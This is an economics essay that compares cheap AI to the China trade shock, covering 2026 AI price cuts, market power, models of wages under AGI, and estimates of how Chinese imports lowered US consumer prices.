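In late 2026 AI companies were cutting prices sharply. They charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often less than a word. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) traces the changes over the summer. OpenAI launched a small model called Luna in June at $6 per million tokens of output and cut the price to $1.20 at the end of July. Without the cut, according to a chart OpenAI published, Luna would have been worse value than a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Soon afterwards Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for its Sonnet 5 model. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) attributes both decisions to Chinese competition.

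Prices fell again on 22 September, when OpenAI and Anthropic both released cheaper models. The table shows what they then charged per million tokens, as reported in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's article on the price war, *OpenAI和Anthropic开打“价格战”，同日推出“廉价模型”* (2026).

| Model | Company | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | OpenAI | $10 | $50 |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $10 | $50 |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4 | $20 |
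| Sol | OpenAI | $2 | $10 |
| Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The best models cost 100 times as much as the cheapest. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.1 on most tasks for 40 percent of the price, so customers who pay the top price get better results only on the hardest tasks. On ordinary tasks, a company with the best model can charge only a little more than the price of the next-best model.

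A monopolist can charge up to what it would cost to have people do the work, but a company with rivals has to keep its prices close to theirs. If a second company could make Home's shirts for 0.30 services, the price would fall from 0.45 to about 0.30. Even with a tenth of working hours idle, real income would then be 16 percent above its level before trade instead of 5 percent below.

Open-weight models make it harder for a few companies to control the price of AI. Their developers publish the trained model, so any firm with suitable hardware can run it or sell access to it. Many of these models come from China, and figures from the cloud company Vercel show them taking market share from American developers. If OpenAI and Anthropic both raised their prices, customers could switch to these models.

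Economists and lawyers disagree about whether this competition will last. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* summarises a study by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who think the market for the most advanced models may become extremely concentrated because training takes so much computing power and data. TOTM's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* replies that lasting market power has yet to appear after several years of investigations and investment. The price cuts of 2026 support this reply for now, but they don't refute Korinek and Vipra, because price wars can also drive out weaker competitors.

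Some market power may encourage innovation. Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that the AI industry is highly innovative despite having only a few companies. Athey and Scott Morton also accept that companies may invest less in new models if regulators limit their profits too strictly. Low prices today could therefore hurt a country that buys AI if they delay better models.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid about twice what the company spent on compute, the computing capacity it needs to train and run its models. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the company took in $11.6 billion that quarter and spent $5.6 billion on compute. If some of that compute went into training new models, the markup on serving one more customer was even higher.

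Very little of this markup became profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the first half of the year, which leaves out some costs such as paying staff in shares, was 10 percent of revenue. Revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter, but the company returned to an operating loss, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic's high markup and thin profit so far are what one would expect of a company that spends the difference between its prices and the cost of each sale on developing its next product.

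Athey and Scott Morton warn that a bottleneck anywhere in the supply chain can keep prices high, and they cite Nvidia's dominance in advanced chips as an example. An AI company that competes hard for customers may be paying much of its revenue to a supplier that faces little competition, so low profits at AI companies don't prove that buyers receive the savings.

Investors also expect much more from Anthropic than it earns now. Before the company sold shares to the public, Tully reported an expected valuation of $1.8 to $2 trillion, at least 55 times its annualized revenue in early 2026. Buyers at that price must be counting on enormous sales, much wider margins or both. Those counting on wider margins are betting that the price war will end.

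The company has also signed contracts for computing capacity worth $630 billion, and it can't cancel about 70 percent of them. A company that must pay for capacity whether or not anyone uses it has a reason to cut prices until customers fill it. In the short run, heavy investment may therefore help buyers more than it helps shareholders.

### Profits that stay in the country

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, so AI is not an import for most American buyers. The companies' profits count towards US national income, except for the share that goes to foreign shareholders. Much of the harm in Athey and Scott Morton's model comes from fees flowing abroad, which is mainly a risk for countries that import AI. But the two economists suggest that the model may also roughly describe a country where AI profits reach only a small part of the population.

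To see why, suppose in the shirt example that a few of Home's residents own the company that sells shirts at 0.45, while foreign suppliers still make each shirt for 0.25. A tenth of the hours are idle, as before. The owners spend their profit in Home, and the country's real income is 22 percent higher than before trade. Yet people who live on wages still consume 100 shirts and 45 services between them, 5 percent less than before trade, while the owners receive 22 percent of all income.

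If a country's own residents own the AI companies, the profits stay in the country, which then faces a problem of distribution instead of a national loss. The government can tax these profits to help displaced workers, but it may find a foreign supplier's profits harder to tax. Workers who own shares, directly or through a pension fund, also get some of the profit back. Whether the typical household gains depends on how much of the profit it receives in these ways. Athey and Scott Morton add that concentrated ownership, even at home, could give AI companies enough political influence to resist such taxes.

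### How a socially minded company would price AI

An AI company could also choose to charge less than the market would bear. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance its shareholders' financial interests with those of the people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

*The Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025) works out what a company with such aims should charge if it had a monopoly on an AI that could do a particular kind of work. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but following the paper's advice would cost an AI company money.

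They start from Lerner's rule for a company that wants only profit, and add a term for its other aims:

(*P* − *MC*) / *P* = *M* / ε

*P* is the price, *MC* is the cost of one more unit, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. *M* is 1 for a company that wants only profit. It falls towards 0 as the company gives more weight to the economy's total gains, which are largest when *P* equals *MC*. *M* rises if the AI competes with poorer households or if the company wants to avoid cutting anyone's wages. If ε is 4 and *MC* is $30, a company that wants only profit charges $40, while a company with an *M* of 0.5 charges about $34.

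Lehr and Restrepo then applied their formulas to 525 American occupations. They assumed that in each one, an AI could do the work at half the cost of a person and workers would leave at a rate of 4 percent a year. The table shows how far above cost the price should be.

| What the price-setter cares about | At first | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 32% | 50% |
| Profit and the economy's total gains | 15% | 20% |
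| Profit, total gains, fairness and stable wages | 33% for the lowest-paid work, 15% for the highest-paid | 20% |
| The same social aims, but profit counts no more than anyone else's income | 7% for the lowest-paid work, under 1% for the highest-paid | 0% |

A company that wants only profit raises its price over time because workers who could have undercut it move to other jobs. A company that also cares about wages starts with a high price to give workers time to adjust, then lowers it.

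Concern for the poor makes surprisingly little difference to the case for protecting cashiers' wages. Cashiers are among the lowest-paid workers in the United States, but many live with better-paid relatives, and the average cashier's household is at the 42nd percentile of income. Protecting their wages therefore helps many households that are not poor and misses many of the poorest, which earn no wages.

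Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a socially minded monopolist should mostly not use its market power. They also oppose taxing AI to protect workers, because a monopolist's high prices already slow their replacement. A tax would raise prices further for consumers and give workers little extra protection.

This assumes that more expensive AI protects workers. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, AI and people sell the same work at the same price, so anyone still in the occupation earns more when the AI company charges more. In Athey and Scott Morton's main model, firms have already replaced everyone who did that work, and a higher price for AI can make the displaced workers poorer. Both papers favour cheap AI when the supplier has a monopoly, but their models point to different conclusions about a tax on AI in a competitive market. Evidence on whether firms rehire people when AI gets more expensive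 would help to settle this, but prices have been falling so fast that economists have had little chance to gather it.

Lehr and Restrepo also leave out the cost of developing AI. A company that charged only the cost of each sale would never recover what it spent on training its models. Anthropic charged about twice its computing costs and still made little money, so it could hardly have cut its prices close to those costs without outside funding.

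The advice changes when several companies sell similar AI, because prices are already close to cost and cutting them further brings buyers little extra benefit. A socially minded company should give more weight to the workers its AI replaces, and might keep its price higher for a few years while they find other jobs. But if its rivals don't do the same, customers will switch to them and the workers will lose their jobs anyway.

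## The case that copyable labour breaks the comparison

Chinese factories drew on a huge but finite workforce. As they hired more people, pay rose, and China gradually lost part of its cost advantage. An AI company can add labour by running more copies of the same system, up to the limit of its compute. If compute keeps growing, the cost of AI work may never rise the way Chinese wages did, and the pressure on people who compete with it may not ease.

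### How China's cost advantage narrowed

Hourly pay in Chinese manufacturing rose by 12 percent a year after 2001, according to a Harvard Business Review article quoted in Brookings' *Future Development reads the manufacturing dreams and nightmares of China*. Between 2004 and 2014, wages nearly tripled after adjusting for productivity. Hanson (2020) explains in *Who Will Fill China's Shoes?* that the labour force stopped growing and then began to shrink, while far more young people went to university. Both changes seem to have raised the relative pay of less-educated workers, whose low wages had given China its advantage in clothing and shoes.

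China's share of world exports in ten labour-intensive product groups rose from 22.8 percent in 2001 to 39.2 percent in 2013, then fell to 31.6 percent in 2018. The shares of Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan had already risen and fallen in the same way. Their combined share dropped from 24.8 percent in 1988 to 4.8 percent in 2018.

However, rising wages have done little to weaken China's position in labour-intensive exports. *China's Mercantilist Squeeze on Developing Countries* (Chatterjee and Subramanian, 2026) reports that a Chinese clothing worker now earns about $10,000 a year, five times as much as one in Bangladesh and four times as much as one in India. Yet China has kept much of the business by making more of the cloth and other inputs itself. In clothing, textiles, leather and footwear, it accounted for 64 percent of the value added in developing countries' exports in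 2023, the same share as ten years earlier. Chatterjee and Subramanian suspect that an undervalued currency helped, though they call their evidence suggestive. Competitors of a low-cost producer can therefore wait a long time before its rising wages make them more competitive.

### When AI has something better to do

AI isn't paid a wage, but it uses compute, which could become expensive if people find enough uses for it. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published on his economics blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith argues that people could still have well-paid work even if AI were better than them at every job, because of comparative advantage.

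In his example, a human doctor provides $200 worth of care in an hour. One unit of compute could provide $1,000 worth of care in the same time, or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it on patients would produce $1,000 less value, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patients.

The example also implies a ceiling on the doctor's pay, set by the cost of replacing the doctor with compute. A unit of compute does the work of five doctors, so replacing one takes a fifth of a unit. While a unit earns $2,000 an hour in engineering, that fifth costs $400, and no hospital would spend $400 to save $200. If companies build many more data centres and finish the most valuable engineering projects, an extra unit of compute will earn less and replacing the doctor will become cheaper.

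| What a unit of compute earns in engineering, per hour | Cost of replacing a doctor for an hour | The most the doctor can earn |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 | $100 |
| $100 | $20 | $20 |

The doctor has a job in every row, but in the last row the job pays $20 an hour. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) objects to the whole line of argument because comparative advantage is consistent with any wage, including one too low to buy food.

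Smith replies that no amount of compute would make comparative advantage irrelevant, because more AI makes society richer, and richer people spend more, which raises the value of AI's best uses. In the example, a unit would keep earning $2,000 however many units there were. That could happen only if valuable new uses appear as fast as new data centres.

For decades the price of computation fell steadily, which means each extra calculation was worth less than the one before. That pattern may have changed recently. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* that the H100, an Nvidia chip for running AI, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had come out and the world had much more compute. Better models make an hour on the same chip more valuable.

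High chip rents support Smith's argument, but a worker's pay also depends on how much chip time an AI needs to do the same job. The cost of running a system as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, according to an essay on Econlib, an economics website. For people who sell only what such a system can do, the ceiling on pay fell just as steeply. That ceiling can keep falling while chip rents rise, if better software does the work with fewer chips.

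The essay argues that physics will soon stop compute from getting much cheaper. It divides the spacing of today's transistor gates, 48 nanometres, by the width of a carbon atom, and concludes that chips can become only about 140 times as dense. But transistors cover a surface, so shrinking them 140-fold in both length and width would fit nearly 20,000 times as many on a chip. Companies can also add compute by building more chips.

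Smith says his defence also requires that whatever limits the supply of AI be something people don't need. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed urban land and human attention, and when cars arrived, people had more profitable uses for both. If energy limits AI, the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until ordinary people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith thinks chip factories are a tighter limit for now, since the cost of building one has doubled about every four years. He also favours laws to stop data centres taking too much land and energy, which would make compute scarcer and so raise the ceiling on wages.

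### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, who also co-wrote the paper on how a socially minded company would price AI, models the long run in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all valuable work with enough compute, and that compute then grows without limit. His "compute" includes the energy and machines needed for physical work. If patients prefer a human therapist, he treats therapy as work that takes an unusually large amount of compute to match.

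He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy or advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Accessory work, which he also calls supplementary, can stay fixed without holding back growth, though people would miss it if it disappeared. His examples include crafts, hospitality and literature.

In this model AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, which is consistent with Ricardo even though it seems to contradict him. Suppose AI did only engineering and people did only medicine. Engineering output would grow with compute, but the number of medical appointments would stay the same. If medicine is a bottleneck, appointments become more and more valuable until it is profitable to move some compute into medicine, and AI then does both jobs. Similarly, in ordinary trade a very large country may make both goods and set their relative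 price, while a small partner makes only one.

When all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the amount of compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replace everyone who works, and *A* is what one more unit of compute produces. A person's wage is *A* times the compute needed to replace them. If an accountant does work that would otherwise take four units, hiring the accountant frees those units for something else. At $10 of output per unit per hour, the accountant is worth $40 an hour, and competition between employers pushes the wage to that level.

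The table shows an economy with ten such accountants.

| Units of compute | Output per hour | Total wages per hour | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $1,000 | $400 | 40% |
| 360 | $4,000 | $400 | 10% |
| 3,960 | $40,000 | $400 | 1% |

Wages stay the same while output grows fortyfold, and nearly all the income goes to the owners of compute. If half the accountants stopped working, output would fall by 20 percent in the first row but by only 0.5 percent in the last, which is what the paper's title refers to.

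Companies may leave some accessory work entirely to people because so many are available to do it cheaply. That work pays even less than the compute needed to replace them would cost. If it paid more, companies would automate it.

How soon this would matter depends on how much compute it takes to do a person's work. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. If compute doubled every year, it would match 8 billion brains in about 16 years at the lower estimate and 23 at the higher. The labour share could then be at most half, compared with about 60 percent in recent history. The economist Tom Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, starts instead with 100 million AI workers as capable as people, roughly one for each high-end chip that may exist in 2030. If they doubled every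 year, there would be more than 3 billion by 2035. Nobody knows which conversion from compute to workers is more accurate, and both assume that AI can already do everything.

In the model, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Restrepo proves this by imagining a group of workers who leave and set up an economy without AI. They could produce as much as they used to, so if they choose to stay, their wages must be at least as high as before. Countries had a similar choice in principle during the China shock, since they could always stop trading.

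But the result applies to workers as a group. A surgeon earns a premium because surgery is essential and few people can do it, and that premium disappears when AI can do all of a surgeon's work. If compute is scarce at that point, AI takes over gradually and wages change smoothly, but if compute is plentiful and only the software was missing, the surgeon's pay drops as soon as the software works. Smith cites a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages also collapse suddenly, though only partially, when machines learn the last task.

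### More workers than tools

The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Workers use buildings, roads and machines too, and Barnett shows how wages can fall if these don't keep up with the number of AI workers. He uses a standard production function:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*

*Y* is output, *L* is labour, *K* is physical capital, and *A* now stands for the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output:

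wage = *a* × *A* × *L*^(*a* − 1) × *K*^*b*

Since *a* is less than 1, the wage falls when *L* rises and nothing else changes. If AI can do everything a person can, each copy counts as another worker. The table shows the result when *a* is two-thirds and *b* is one-third.

| Labour | Capital | Technology | Change in the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | No change | No change | −54% |
| 10 times as much | 3 times as much | No change | −33% |
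| 10 times as much | 3 times as much | 1.5 times as productive | About 0 |
| 10 times as much | 10 times as much | No change | 0 |

Barnett thinks the number of AI workers could easily grow faster than capital at first. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. But AI workers could also build factories and do research. Cunningham calculates that if the number of researchers grew by 100 percent a year instead of 5 percent, productivity would grow 20 times as fast under one standard model. On these assumptions wages could rise for many years, which Barnett considers plausible.

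He is more pessimistic about the long run, because nobody can manufacture more land. If land accounts for a tenth of production, labour for six-tenths and capital for three-tenths, multiplying both labour and capital by ten lowers wages by 21 percent. Better technology can make up for this only while there is technology left to discover. Population growth similarly kept wages near subsistence before the Industrial Revolution, but wages couldn't stay below that level for long, because people starved and labour became scarce again. AI workers don't need food, so wages could stay below human subsistence.

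Barnett guesses that there is about a one-in-three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, though this figure doesn't come from the equations. He also stresses that people could live on dividends or government payments. Restrepo argues that even if wages fell, the combined income from labour, land and other scarce resources would still rise, so landowners could gain from the same growth that impoverished tenants.

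### Work that people might keep

All of these results require AI to be able to do everything. If even a few essential tasks remain beyond it, people who do those tasks become more valuable as AI makes everything else abundant, and in Korinek and Suh's model their wages can rise without limit. Econlib gives the example of radiologists, who talk to patients and decide on treatment as well as reading scans. The example describes radiology well today, but we can't infer much about AGI from it, because an AI that can't do the rest of the job isn't AGI by Restrepo's definition.

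People might also pay for human work because a human does it. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, expects employment to shift towards what he calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, hospitality and crafts. He cites Starbucks, which automated more of its work, decided this was a mistake and started hiring more baristas per shop. A job can be relational even if AI does most of it, as when a doctor only explains the diagnosis and reassures the patient.

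Imas's *What will be scarce?* bases the forecast partly on how spending changes as people get richer. It relies on *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021), a study of the historical shift from farming to manufacturing and then to services. By Imas's account, the study attributes more than three-quarters of the shift to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. Imas also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent but that of an AI-generated one by only 21 percent. This suggests that people see AI's work as easy to reproduce, though art buyers may care more about reproducibility than patients or parents do.

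Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch, shows how even a mild taste for human work could keep the labour share high. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he supposes that a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − *e*^−*K*) + (1 − *e*^−*L*)

where *K* is now the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* is the quantity of human services. Machines can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as people can. But if each person gets one unit of human services, those services take 9 percent of spending when there is one unit of machine-made goods, 52 percent when there are five and 99 percent when there are ten. Once people have more machine-made goods than they can enjoy, an extra one is worth almost nothing.

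Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because machines will also make new kinds of goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers, but people invented cars and smartphones instead. In the formula, if new inventions kept an extra machine-made good as valuable as it was when there was only one unit, ten units would reduce the share of human services from 9 percent to 1 percent. Human services also take up time, so someone who prefers a self-driving taxi won't choose a human driver even if the ride is free.

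Imas infers future tastes from what rich households buy now. In an exchange on Imas's blog, Trammell objected that this is like using the spending of rich people in medieval England to predict what an ordinary American buys today. He is right that spending depends as much on which goods exist as on income, and the shift to services took place when nearly everything still needed human labour. But making more of a good doesn't guarantee that it takes a larger share of spending. Patel mentions that the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen.

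Imas claims only that labour's share of income won't fall to zero, and he accepts that it may shrink. He also says economists lack data on what people would pay to keep a human involved. Trammell is predicting only labour's share of income, and labour's pay could still rise as that share falls.

### The cheap online labour that already exists

When Cunningham worked at OpenAI, he used to raise a different objection. Companies in rich countries can already hire cheap workers abroad over the internet, yet this work is only a small part of the economy. Since companies want so little of it at today's low prices, he questioned whether output would explode if online labour were free.

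He now thinks the small amount of outsourcing reflects the quality of the labour, because many people work entirely online and earn very good pay. This is a strong answer to the claim that online work has little value, since remote workers in rich countries would be poorly paid too if demand were weak. But "quality" has to include more than skill. A foreign contractor may work in another time zone, speak the language imperfectly or know nothing about the client's business. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's model includes such problems in the extra cost of doing a task at a distance.

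AI removes some of these costs because it works at any hour and writes fluent English, but it may still lack knowledge that a company's staff never wrote down. Current spending on outsourcing is therefore probably a low estimate of the demand for AI that is as good as a company's own staff.

It is harder to tell how much higher demand would go. High salaries for remote engineers show what companies will pay for the engineers they have now, not for 100 million more. A company might pay its tenth engineer $200,000 a year but have nothing useful for its thousandth to do. If companies whose AI already matches their remote staff bought far more work from it than they ever had from people, that would be better evidence of high demand.

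### When AI would stay like China

Whether AI behaves like a very large exporter or like something new depends mainly on how many tasks it can do and whether compute stays scarce.

| | Compute stays scarce | Compute grows faster than its valuable uses |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do some tasks | Most like China: AI gets dearer as demand grows, and displaced workers can do other things | Pay collapses for the tasks AI can do, but may rise for the others |
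| AI can do every task | People keep jobs, at wages that depend on the price of compute | Wages fall behind output, and may fall outright if land or capital runs short |

China fits the top left because its factories replaced some kinds of work and had to raise wages as workers became scarce. In the top right, the outcome depends on whether displaced workers can do the remaining tasks, which many factory workers already struggled to do.

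For buyers of AI, the equivalent of rising Chinese wages would be a rising price for the same quality of work. So far that price has fallen steeply. A rise could mean that compute has become scarce or that AI companies have stopped competing.

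## How far prices fell and whose purchasing power rose

A low-cost producer benefits shoppers only if its low costs lower the prices they pay. Importers, wholesalers and shops stood between Chinese factories and American households, and any of them could have kept the savings. Economists call the share of a cost reduction that reaches buyers "pass-through". They agree that trade with China lowered American prices, but their estimates of what the average household saved range from about $200 to $1,500 a year. Economists have good data on the price of AI itself, but very little on what businesses that buy AI charge their own customers.

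### Prices in American shops

In *What are the Price Effects of Trade?*, Jaravel and Sager (2019) used the individual price records behind the US consumer price index. Government staff collect about 80,000 of these prices a month from some 23,000 shops and other outlets, following the same product in the same place for as long as they can. Jaravel and Sager sorted the records into 222 categories covering everything households buy except housing, and compared price changes with the growth of China's market share between 1991 and 2007.

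China sells a lot of electronics, which tend to get cheaper wherever they are made, so a simple comparison could overstate how much China lowered prices. To isolate the growth in Chinese supply, Jaravel and Sager used two methods from research on jobs. One relies on the threat of higher tariffs that PNTR removed, and the other on China's sales to eight other rich countries.

They estimate, using the tariff threat, that consumer prices in a category fell by 2.23 percent for each percentage point of the market that China gained. Using China's sales elsewhere gives 1.44 percent, and combining the two gives 1.91 percent. With sampling error, the combined figure could be from about 1.2 to 2.7 percent.

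Prices in exposed and sheltered categories had followed similar paths before the shock. A worldwide fall in the cost of making televisions would have lowered French prices too, but they did not react similarly to the American law. Both checks make it more likely that Chinese competition caused the fall. The size of the fall is less certain. In a 2018 draft, Jaravel and Sager had estimated it at about 3 percent for 2000 to 2007.

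### Why American manufacturers cut their prices

A price fall of nearly 2 percent for each point of market share that Chinese goods gain is too large to come from those goods alone. If Chinese products have 5 percent of a market, they have to become 40 percent cheaper to lower the average price by 2 percent, and a cut that large would raise their share by much more than one point. American-made goods must have become cheaper too. Jaravel and Sager confirmed this using price collectors' notes on where each item came from. American goods accounted for 44 to 85 percent of the overall fall, depending on the method.

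Lower production costs don't explain these cuts. American factories in these industries paid their own workers only about 11 cents of each dollar they received, so wages would have had to fall by about 20 percent to lower prices by 2 percent. Earlier research found that wages fell by only about 0.4 percent. Productivity in the exposed industries seems to have declined, and cheaper Chinese parts don't explain the cuts either.

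The remaining factor is the markup, the ratio of a firm's price to the cost of making one more unit. Among publicly traded companies, markups fell by an average of 1.75 percentage points for each percentage point of market share that China gained. They fell most at the companies that had charged the highest markups, and consumer prices fell most in industries with only a few large American producers. The 1.75 figure is a rough estimate, and because of sampling error alone, the true figure could be close to zero or above 3. But the other evidence also suggests that Chinese competition reduced American manufacturers' margins.

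Jaravel and Sager use a simple model to show how a small gain in market share can go with a large fall in prices. When a Chinese rival cuts its price by 1 percent, an American firm cuts its own by Γ/(1 + Γ) percent, where Γ measures how strongly its markup responds to competition. Other research puts Γ at about 0.6, so a Chinese price cut of 10 percent leads to an American one of 3.75 percent. The expected percentage fall in average prices, for each point of market share that China gains, is

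(1 + Γ/*S*) / [(σ − 1)(1 − *S*)]

where *S* is China's initial market share and σ measures how readily buyers switch between the two countries' products. If *S* is 4.5 percent and σ is 5, the formula gives 3.7 percent. If American firms never changed their markups, Γ would be zero and the fall would be only 0.26 percent. The estimate of 1.91 percent lies between the two. American firms that match part of a Chinese price cut keep most of their customers, so China's market share hardly moves while everyone pays less.

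Market share is therefore a poor guide to how much a cheap producer saves its buyers. An accounting firm might lose no clients to AI and still have to lower its fees because clients could plausibly switch to it. If the firm instead buys AI to cut its own costs, clients need competition from other firms that have done the same to get lower fees. The evidence from China is weaker for savings from cheaper inputs. Bai and Stumpner (2019), in *Estimating US Consumer Gains from Chinese Imports*, tried to measure whether cheaper Chinese inputs lowered the price of American consumer goods, but their estimate was too imprecise to tell.

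### What $411,464 per displaced job means

Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid for something and what they did pay. Jaravel and Sager calculated how much of it Chinese competition created for each job that it displaced:

surplus per displaced job = (price effect / employment effect) × (spending / jobs)

On average in the data, Americans spend about $390 million a year on an industry's products for every 1,000 Americans it employs. If China gains one percentage point of the market in an industry of that size, prices fall by 1.91 percent and buyers save about $7.4 million a year. Employment falls by 1.815 percent, or about 18 jobs. Using unrounded figures, buyers save $411,464 a year for each job lost. This estimate ranges from $288,147 to $477,555, depending on the method and on how much weight the industries most exposed to China receive.

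The amount is so large partly because these industries employ few people compared with what Americans spend on their products. The average job paid about $33,000 a year.

The $411,464 figure is the total of small savings by a very large number of buyers, divided by the much smaller number of jobs lost. Jaravel and Sager estimate that lower prices were worth about $1,500 a year to the average household by 2007, which did little to make up for a displaced worker's lost wage of $33,000. Some of the savings also came out of American manufacturers' profits, so the country as a whole gained less than buyers saved.

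In a summary for general readers, Jaravel and Sager argue that consumers gained enough to compensate everyone who lost a job. They admit it would be hard to identify which people lost their jobs because of trade.

The 2018 draft gave a much lower figure, $101,250 per lost manufacturing job, even though its estimated price effect was larger. According to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, that amount corresponds to more than $202 billion in national consumer gains, which implies about 2 million lost jobs. The draft compared a national gain with a national job loss, whereas the 2019 calculation compares one industry with another. Because the figure can quadruple depending on the method, it shows only that the savings were large relative to the lost wages.

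### Larger and smaller estimates

*How Did China's WTO Entry Affect U.S. Prices?* (Amiti, Dai and colleagues, 2017) estimates that China's entry lowered the US price index for manufactured goods by 7.6 percent over six years. Bai and Stumpner found a fall of only 2.1 percent over 11 years for tradable consumer goods. *Do US consumers benefit from Chinese imports?* (Stumpner and Bai, 2019) converts this into a saving of about $200 per household in 2015.

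| | Prices studied | Period | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amiti and colleagues | Manufactured goods bought by households and firms | 2000–2006 | 7.6% lower |
| Jaravel and Sager | Everything households buy except housing | 2000–2007 | $1,500 a year per household by 2007 |
| Bai and Stumpner | Consumer goods with barcodes, with food the largest group | 2004–2015 | 2.1% lower, or about $200 per household in 2015 |

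Amiti and colleagues get a large number partly because they count extra choice as a price cut. Suppose that every product on sale in 2000 is still available in 2006, and that λ is the share of spending in 2006 that still goes to those products. The arrival of new products then multiplies the price index by

λ^(1/(ρ − 1))

where ρ measures how readily buyers switch between products. If half of spending goes to new products and ρ is 5, the index falls by 16 percent even though no price has changed. If ρ is 3, it falls by 29 percent. By this measure, greater variety lowered the price index for Chinese imports by 46 percent between 2000 and 2006.

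Buyers gain from having more choice, but the size of the gain depends heavily on ρ. The official price records follow a fixed number of items, so Jaravel and Sager couldn't count this gain. The index that Amiti and colleagues use also includes parts and machinery that only firms buy. But their estimate is narrower than the others in one respect, because it covers only the effects of WTO entry and not the rest of China's growth.

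The gap between the two estimates for households is harder to explain. Bai and Stumpner used records from about 60,000 households that scanned the barcodes on their shopping, and found that prices fell by 0.36 percent for each 1 percent decline in the share of spending that went to American-made goods. American producers had 82 percent of this market in 2004, so a loss of one percentage point would have lowered prices by about 0.4 percent. Jaravel and Sager's estimate for each percentage point gained by China is more than four times as large.

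Bai and Stumpner may have found a weaker effect partly because households scan groceries more reliably than televisions, and barcode records cover little of the clothing and electronics in which China did best. But they got a similar result from producer prices for all of manufacturing, so gaps in the barcode data can't be the whole explanation. Their data also begin in 2004, when many American producers had already faced years of Chinese competition. Jaravel and Sager found that an extra percentage point of Chinese market share lowers prices much less in industries where China is already well established, which fits a weaker effect in the later period.

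The $200 is about half a percent of household income in Bai and Stumpner's sample. Jaravel and Sager describe their $1,500 gain as about 2 percent of purchasing power, although it is 3 percent of the $49,638 that the average household spent in 2007. Lower prices from Chinese competition therefore probably raised the average household's purchasing power by between half a percent and 3 percent. Even 3 percent is a modest gain over most of a decade.

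### Why these estimates don't give the overall price level

All three teams compared products with each other, and such comparisons miss anything that affects every price at once. If shoes become 10 percent cheaper while haircuts stay the same price, the difference is 10 points. It is also 10 points if shoes fall by 7 percent and haircuts rise by 3 percent, perhaps because people spend the money they save on shoes at the hairdresser. To turn these differences into a total price change, economists have to assume that the shock did not change the prices of unexposed products. Bai and Stumpner's 2.1 percent and Jaravel and Sager's $1,500 both depend on this assumption.

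The assumption is doubtful because central banks such as the Federal Reserve try to keep overall inflation low and steady. If cheap imports pull inflation below the rate the Fed wants, it can hold interest rates lower, which encourages spending and pushes up other prices and wages.

Workers can gain just as much when the Fed keeps cheaper goods from lowering the overall price level. Suppose goods make up a quarter of spending and get 4 percent cheaper while nothing else changes. The price level falls by 1 percent, and a worker on the same pay can buy 1 percent more. If the Fed prevents that fall, goods might get 3 percent cheaper while other prices and wages rise by 1 percent. The price level stays the same, but the worker can still buy 1 percent more. A retired person whose pension is fixed in dollars gains only if the price level falls.

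A low-cost producer can therefore benefit households even when inflation holds steady. If AI makes office work much cheaper, the effect should appear in the prices of some services relative to others, and in wages relative to prices, but perhaps not in the inflation rate.

### Rich and poor households

Jaravel and Sager found that prices fell much more for products that less educated people buy. In categories with a below-average share of sales to college graduates, prices fell by 4.28 percent for each percentage point of market share that China gained, compared with 0.91 percent in the other categories. However, China's market share grew fastest in categories such as consumer electronics, on which better-off households spend more of their money.

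Which of these effects is stronger depends on an assumption. The table shows how much more or less the better-off group gained relative to its spending, as a percentage of the average household's gain.

| Groups compared | Prices respond equally in every category | Prices respond more in categories that poorer households favour |
|---|---|---|
| College graduates and everyone else | 6% more | 10% less |
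| Incomes above and below $60,000 | 8% more | 20% less |
| Incomes above $100,000 and below $30,000 | 15% more | 23% less |

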